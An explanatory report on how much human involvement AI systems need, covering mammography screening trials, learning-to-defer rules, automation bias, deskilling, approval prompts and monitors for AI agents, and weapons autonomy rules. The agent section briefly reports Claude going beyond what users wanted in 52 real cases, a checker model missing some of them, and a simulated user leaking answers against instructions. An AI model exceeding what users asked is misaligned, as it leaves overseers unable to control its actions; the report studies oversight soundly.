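In the wildfire game, the program limited the player's choices by the same rule at every step. Medical screening can vary human involvement much more from case to case, because only a few of its thousands of similar images show disease. If software can identify the images that probably show disease, doctors can spend most of their time on those.

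### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The readers find cancer in well under 1% of the women, so nearly all of this work goes into images of healthy breasts. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether an AI could decide which images need a second reader.

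In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each image scored 1 to 9, and two read each image scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 to 10. They were to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

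The table shows how unevenly the cancers were spread in the AI group, using interim results from the first 80,033 women in the trial.

| Risk score | Women | Readers per image | Cancers found | Images per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the control group (46,345 against 83,231). Its radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the control group (p = .052), and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

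The final results cover about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = .031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a range of uncertainty from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

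This is strong evidence that the whole procedure works at least as well as double reading, with far less human work. It is much weaker evidence about the value of the second reader, because the AI group had fewer readings and more help with each one. The scores and marks may have raised detection while the loss of the second reader lowered it by less. A third group, in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's help, would have separated the two effects. The trial also used a single reading centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

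A higher detection rate at screening can also mislead, because it rises if doctors find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern when the AI group had more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue (60 against 38). In the final results, however, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for these early ones, which makes the concern less serious.

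### Mammograms that nobody would read

A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial does not show whether an AI could safely clear low-risk women without a radiologist. In the interim results, leaving images the AI scored 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed at most six of the 244 cancers that screening found.

The true loss could be larger, because the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked less carefully at images with low ones. If a misleadingly low score caused a radiologist to miss a cancer, that cancer would not be among the six. The trial's designers intended the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers.

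*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* offers a partial check, because it applied an AI's scores to mammograms that radiologists had already read. Of 949 cancers found at screening, 26 (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7, close to the 2.5% in MASAI. This comparison gives little sign that low scores led the Swedish radiologists to miss many more cancers, although the two samples differ in other ways. The Norwegian sample also contained 305 cancers diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had not caught these at screening, and the AI also gave 109 of them scores of 1 to 7.

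A radiologist may also have information that is not in the image. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 women called back after a single reading had reported symptoms themselves, such as a lump. A programme that left low-risk images unread would need another way to respond to those reports.

### Rules for handing over a case

The score of 10 in MASAI was a fixed cut-off. Researchers have studied since at least 1970 how a machine should choose such a cut-off, when C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it declines to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and handing over a case always costs c. If the machine's best answer to case x is right with probability p(x), answering costs 1 − p(x) on average. It should therefore answer only if

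p(x) ≥ 1 − c.

This rule treats the person who receives the case as equally good at every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with the expert's own chance of error. If the expert is right on case x with probability e(x), and their time costs t, the machine should hand over the case when

e(x) − t ≥ p(x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error counts as a loss of 1, a doctor's time counts as a loss of 0.02 per scan, and doctors are right on 90% of all scans. Handing a scan to a doctor then has an average loss of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, so under Chow's rule the machine answers whenever it is at least 88% likely to be right.

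| Scan | AI right | Doctor right | Chow's rule | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 85% | 70% | Doctor | AI |
| Clear image of a rare disease | 92% | 98% | AI | Doctor |

Chow's rule gives each scan to the worse reader for that scan, for a total expected loss of 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The comparison gives each scan to the better reader, which reduces the total to 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. Both rules send one scan to the doctor, so the amount of human involvement is the same. The comparison is in effect the earlier break-even calculation, applied to each case separately, with a doctor who judges it afresh.

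In practice nobody knows p(x) or e(x), so a system has to learn them from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary image classifier, for handing over the case. If q is the share of its total confidence that the network gives to each output, the training penalty for one example is

−log q(right answer) − [expert was right] × log q(hand over),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the network can lower the penalty only by giving more weight to the right answer. When the expert was right, giving weight to handing over lowers it too. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the weight on handing over settles at e/(1 + e) and the weight on the best answer at p/(1 + p's rival e), that is, p/(1 + e). Because both have the same denominator, choosing the larger output is the same as comparing e with p. For the clear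 scan above, the two outputs are 0.98/1.98 = 0.495 and 0.92/1.98 = 0.465, so the doctor gets it.

Learning both jobs together can lead to a different AI. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a simple classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. If it tries to fit both groups, it fits neither well. If the expert is already perfect on the larger group, the classifier should ignore that group and specialise in the smaller one. The best AI for such a team would therefore score poorly if tested alone.

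Their experiments on chest X-rays used simulated experts, so the results do not show how real doctors would perform on the cases sent to them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later extensions to several experts. It also points out that earlier training penalties of this type do not guarantee that training will find a perfect division of the work, even when the available models could achieve one.

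### When a confidence score misleads

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial AI, so *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a separate program that uses only the confidence score the AI already produces.

1. It takes past cases with a known diagnosis, the AI's score and the doctors' decision.
2. For each score, it estimates how often the AI and the doctors were right, separately for sick and healthy patients.
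3. It marks the ranges of scores in which the doctors did better, after weighing missed disease against false alarms.
4. It sends new cases in those ranges to doctors, who diagnose them without the AI, and accepts the AI's answer for the rest.

On records from 25,856 British women, CoDoC matched the cancer detection of double reading while reducing readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also reduced the number of women called back from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Unlike in MASAI, most of the images would not have been read by any doctor. But the records were old, from doctors' ordinary work, and doctors might read differently if they received only the cases an AI could not settle.

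CoDoC learns which ranges of an AI's confidence scores to hand over to a doctor. It does not always hand over the least confident cases, because the doctor may be no better at them than the AI. In a test on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then let CoDoC learn its rule directly from the test cases, with up to ten ranges of scores to hand over. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on those two systems, so the best number of cases to hand over based on their confidence scores alone was close to zero.

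A single score also hides differences between patients. For women over 70 in the British data, the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers. CoDoC handed more of these women's cases to the readers, although it had no information about age, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. It still did not beat the readers in that group, though a rule that also used the patient's age might have.

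Cut-offs are hard to set when disease is rare. One of the American datasets had only 26 cancers for tuning the rule. With so few, many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores, and it did better on that dataset than a direct search for the best cut-offs.

A threshold that once worked may also stop working. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a programme that kept its old rule after the update would send a different set of women to a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem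 from a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where it had no influence on patients' care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the thresholds. In simulations on older images, using the AI as the second reader had cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, but those gains would depend on setting the thresholds correctly.

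### Radiologists, AI or both

In CoDoC, either the AI or a doctor decides each case, while in MASAI a doctor always decides but sees the AI's score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, with the AI's estimated probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the conditions they looked for have no definitive test, so the study used the combined judgement of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer.

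The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own towards the AI's and worked 4% more slowly. They did not become more accurate on average, because the AI's estimates improved their readings when it was confident that a disease was absent but worsened them when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard. They therefore had useful information to add, but did not combine it well with the AI's estimates.

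Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had looked at the same image they had. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to estimate a 30% chance. The AI also estimates 30%, because of the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the right estimate is still 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, combining the two raises the estimate to 62%. With the low weight that radiologists actually gave the AI, it rises to about 40%, which is less wrong but still worse than ignoring the AI.

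The researchers then used the data to calculate who should decide each case, assuming that a human reading costs $10. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should involve a person increases to 51%, and most of those should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate. Compared with assigning a radiologist to every case, this division leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per case.

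This is good evidence that the best share of cases for a person to read lies between none and all. Even with the same radiologists and the same AI, that share depends on how heavily errors are weighted and how people use advice. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would probably take over more cases. The researchers calculated the result from existing readings, so no radiologist in the experiment worked under the proposed division of cases.

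The results do not necessarily conflict with MASAI's. Most mammograms in MASAI had a low risk score, and confident reassurance from an AI was also what helped the chest radiologists. MASAI's radiologists also had an explicit instruction for the highest scores, so they had less to work out for themselves. Some programmes use AI to add human attention instead of removing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This keeps the radiologists' opinions independent of the AI's but adds work.

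### Physicians with a failing AI

Each of these arrangements assumes that the AI keeps working as it did in testing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when its accuracy falls. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

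The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians without its advice. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians agreed with its wrong answers 42% of the time, though they would have made some of those errors unaided.

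Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not help, although researchers often recommend it as a remedy for automation bias because it makes people examine the case themselves. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of the group's own first answers had stayed about the same throughout, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some of them blamed themselves for the growing disagreement.

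Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. This matters for a programme like MASAI, where a single radiologist reads most images after seeing the score. If a software fault gave cancers low scores, those images would lose their second reader, and the first reader would be less suspicious of them.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. Few medical AI systems start getting every case wrong, and the participants had no access to the patient or other test results. In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings, which may have confused people regardless of the AI's advice. The experiment may also understate the danger, because the physicians had no competing tasks or time pressure, and a real fault that affected only a few patients might be harder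 to notice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for unusual patterns across many patients, which no single physician would see. Neely's commentary on the study, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), proposes planting known errors among the AI's answers and measuring how often reviewers catch them. That would estimate the share of errors a reviewer corrects, one of the two numbers in the break-even model. A hospital would also have to measure how often reviewers reject correct answers, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

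### Endoscopists after the introduction of AI

A doctor who works with AI may also become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge's account of fading skills would predict. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious growths on the screen.

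Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant (p = .0089), but it could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods and has no centres that went without AI throughout. Staffing, workload or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The medical news service HMP Global Learning Network reported that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. But a shift in age or sex does not seem to explain the result, because the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for both factors, compared with the 27% implied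 by the raw percentages. Other differences between the patients could still matter.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Three months is a short time for experienced people to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI. This distinction matters in practice because a warning that the AI is off might restore a doctor's attention but not a lost skill. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors who use such systems can keep learning.

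Deferral rules estimate a doctor's accuracy from past cases, so if the decline is real, a rule based on records from before the AI arrived would overestimate that accuracy and send doctors too many cases. Updating the rule would correct this, but doctors would then get fewer cases and less practice, and they might be less accurate by the next update. A hospital could interrupt this cycle by having doctors regularly read some cases without AI, including ones that the AI could handle alone. That would somewhat reduce accuracy or take more time now, and no study described here has measured how many such cases a doctor needs.

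## AI agents that ask, wait for approval or can be interrupted

An AI agent of this kind is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands or controlling a web browser. On a long computer task, it makes hundreds of small decisions that build on earlier ones, whereas a radiologist makes one decision per image and the next image does not depend on it. A person can intervene at many points in the agent's work, and the choice of points determines how many decisions she has to make.

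### Five ways to intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions to finish a task would take four irreversible ones.

| What the person does | Decisions she faces | Main weakness |
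|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 500 | She may stop reading them |
| Approves only irreversible actions | 4, plus false alarms | Somebody has to predict which actions are risky |
| Answers the agent's questions | As many as the agent asks | The agent can be wrong without being unsure |
| Interrupts when something looks wrong | None required | She has to keep watching |
| Reviews the finished work | 1 large one | Errors are harder to find and cost more to fix |

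Approvals and questions keep the person in the loop, while interruptions keep her on the loop.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that combines all five. It first shows the user a plan she can edit. It always needs her approval to upload a file but never to scroll. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask her. She can take over the browser at any time and afterwards check the result against screenshots of each step.

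### How users change with experience

Anthropic's most detailed data come from Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That makes sense, because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt.

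But the figures don't show that individual users changed over time. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked approvals from the start, and they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A count of interruptions also doesn't measure whether they helped.

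Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so this is weak evidence that intervening less improved the work.

The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In about 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. However, Claude classified the stops and interruptions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

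### Approvals that people stop reading

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They may be careless, but a careful user would also accept nearly everything from an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes in a piece of the same title. Partway through each session, the tester saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions instead of the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

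Paid testers probably have less to lose than developers working on their own files, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a system that blocked everything would get a perfect score. In a separate evaluation, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

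Under the break-even model from the start of the report, a checker that stops 83% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones improves the result if more than about 0.5% of actions are harmful. A person who stops 13.6% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses, say, 2% of harmless ones improves it only if more than about 13% are harmful. Both thresholds fall if a harmful action does more damage than a needless refusal, but the automatic checker's threshold remains much lower.

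Auto mode leaves the user with very few decisions. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, because developers can undo those edits. The second model checks riskier actions. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way, and the system prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, but its engineers still advise against replacing careful human review with it where the stakes are high.

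Willison agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps does not work, but points out that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can use, so that a mistake does little damage. This also takes less of the user's attention, because she sets these limits once, before the task starts.

### Task success with a simulated user

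Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help improves an agent's results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. A language model took the place of the human user, commenting on the agent's plan and answering its questions.

| Simulated user | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
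| A stronger model than the agent's | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model, with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that even light human help can improve performance a lot. But the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, so its questions can explain at most about 10 of the 21.6 percentage points by which success rose with the well-informed user. Much of the rest probably came from comments on the plan and from the simulated user's own answers. In 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the user supplied one.

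The well-informed user also had a human-written solution plan for every task, and in 6% of tasks it gave away the answer despite instructions not to. Real users rarely know the solution in advance. Mozannar and colleagues call the gains a lower bound because real people can step in without being asked. But they can also misdirect an agent, and in the honeybee-swarm experiment, simulated operators gave a misleading picture of what people would do.

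The experiment doesn't show how often an agent should ask, because the researchers tested a single short written instruction, which was to seek help only after other attempts had failed. They point out that developers of deferral rules for classifiers have a clear signal of when handing over a case is right, but agents have none. The 2026 AutoResearchClaw experiment came closer to testing the timing, since human input at six chosen points produced better papers than approval at every stage.

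Microsoft also watched 12 real people run three web tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six thought adding an item to a shopping cart needed no approval. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, and two wanted it to ask its questions together in one interruption. One person noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. The study did not measure whether people's involvement improved the results.

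### Review of finished work

If the agent works alone until the end, a person can catch its mistakes only in the final review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviews with 36 people, who each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed basic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

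Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking them whether they were sure would therefore have caught few of the missed defects.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect after finding it, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough.

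People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect (p = .046). The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, planted errors would keep reviewers alert only if they were frequent.

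Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. This weakens the hopeful interpretation of Anthropic's usage data, that experienced users get better at judging when to step in.

### Early questions and late review on longer tasks

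Agents can now attempt much longer tasks than these. The research organisation METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original chart, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

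Longer tasks make early questions more valuable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request, a question costs the user two minutes, and a misunderstanding wastes the whole run. If the run takes 20 minutes, the expected waste is one minute and the question isn't worth asking. If it takes ten hours, the expected waste is 30 minutes. (This counts a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the user's, which exaggerates the loss if she can do something else meanwhile.)

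Regular checks during the work are harder to justify. If an agent completes half of its 24-hour tasks and serious errors occur at a constant rate, the chance of one in each hour's worth of work is about 3%. An hourly reviewer would therefore face an error rate well below the 7.7% at which the alert reviewer in the earlier example breaks even. A reviewer of the whole task would face an error rate of 50%.

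But an error in the first hour can spoil everything built on it, so checking the first steps could still be worthwhile. Late review also becomes harder as tasks grow, and the programmers in the Python experiment missed most hidden defects even in single functions. Asking about the request at the start and reserving plenty of time for review at the end seems a better use of attention than checking briefly every hour.

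A better agent makes fewer mistakes in carrying out a request, but it still can't know preferences that the user never stated. Some finished work also needs human judgement because no automatic test can tell whether it is good. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

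All these arrangements depend on a person who can still recognise a bad result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing current agents erodes that ability.

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the user must judge them while doing her own work. Repeated prompts teach her to approve without thinking. Her skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned, so she becomes worse at spotting errors even when she is paying attention.

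They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, a tired user's quick approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model then produces more such summaries, and users examine its work even less.

They propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's |
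| Better choice of decisions | She reviews related changes together, and software checks what needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many she catches |
| Training | She regularly does the task without AI |
| Scheduling | She takes breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

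The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that users rarely study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on future advances that nobody has demonstrated.

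This position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Polish endoscopists' detection rates fell after AI arrived, which fits the argument, but that study could not separate lost skill from less careful work. At least one remedy has also failed a test, in which physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing a faulty AI's advice did no better than those who saw the advice first.

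Anthropic, by contrast, argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and step in when necessary. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the product it sells is more convenient with fewer prompts. Still, the 13.6% refusal rate supports its argument, as does the MIT finding that operators of unmanned vehicles did worse when the planner prompted them every 30 seconds.

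Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, treat expert attention as scarce and want fewer, better-chosen decisions. They disagree with Anthropic about whether fewer checks are enough. A user who sees only four prompts in 500 actions may read each one carefully now but understand the work less well a year later. Anthropic's data cover too short a period to rule that out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, which would address the loss of skill without bringing back the other 496 prompts.

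### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Even a light schedule of reviews can become tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, so most of the 2,493 interactions went unread.

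The tutors found the workload manageable. They mainly complained that the job was repetitive and that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". For most of the course the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The team used them to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week.

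At that point the researchers also changed the tutors' software. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if the reviewers' comments have no visible effect on the system.

The study had eight people, no comparison group and only about three weeks of the new software, so it can't show how common these problems are. It didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it is evidence about motivation but not accuracy. But it suggests that cutting the number of reviews is not enough to keep people engaged.

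The tutors also gave contradictory comments, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Until the teaching team set a standard, more reviews would only have produced more contradictions.

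## Rules on human involvement in weapons and high-risk AI

Software companies can decide how often their agents ask for approval. For weapons, and for AI in areas such as policing, hiring and medicine, governments have begun to set some requirements for human involvement through law or policy. Some rules require a person to act at a fixed point, for example by approving every target. Others require as much human involvement as the situation needs. Compliance with a fixed rule is easier to check, but the rule will suit some systems badly because the best degree of intervention has varied so much between tasks. A flexible rule avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what the situation needs, and that is often the organisation that wants to use the system.

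### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a flexible standard. Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

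The directive therefore allows weapons that choose their own targets and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Most of its safeguards apply earlier. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. They check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it can't. Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions off. A substantial change to the software, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

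Among the weapons exempt from the senior review are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would be a bad rule for these systems. If 20 missiles were going to hit a ship within 60 seconds and an operator needed five seconds to approve each interception, she could approve only 12, and the other eight missiles would not be intercepted. The same five-second delay would make almost no difference for a drone that circles a building for hours.

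The United States has made this argument at the United Nations, where the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to its position, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes. In a 2018 working paper, the US delegation argued that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The delegation also distinguished judgement from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike has a lot of control over the weapon but uses hardly any judgement.

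That distinction fits the evidence that people stop reading approval requests. The weakness of the US position is that the directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The reviewers who decide what is appropriate also belong to the department that wants the weapon, and its deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

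### The case for meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) again called on states to preserve such control. The phrase is no more precise than the American one. But since 2021 the ICRC has also called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

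Despite their different slogans, both positions rely on limits that people set before the weapon starts looking for targets. They disagree about whether some weapons should be illegal no matter how well they perform, and about whether the rules should bind every state.

One argument for human control is that software may mistake a civilian for a fighter, or behave unpredictably in surroundings its designers did not test. Better software could weaken that argument. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers. Three other arguments for human control would hold even if he were right.

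The first concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. If a highly autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers may not have been able to predict the decision, its commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. One reply is that a commander who releases a weapon she can't predict is responsible for that choice, much as she would be for firing blindly. This reply is strongest if the law makes her liable in advance. It is less convincing if her superiors told her the weapon was safe and she had no way to check.

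The legal argument for human involvement is that the laws of war place duties on people. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC holds that people cannot pass these judgements to a machine. The opposing view is that what matters legally is what happens to civilians, so a commander can meet her duties by choosing a weapon she has good reason to expect will comply. This view is easier to defend for a missile interceptor at sea than for a weapon searching a town, where the value of a target and the number of civilians nearby can change after launch.

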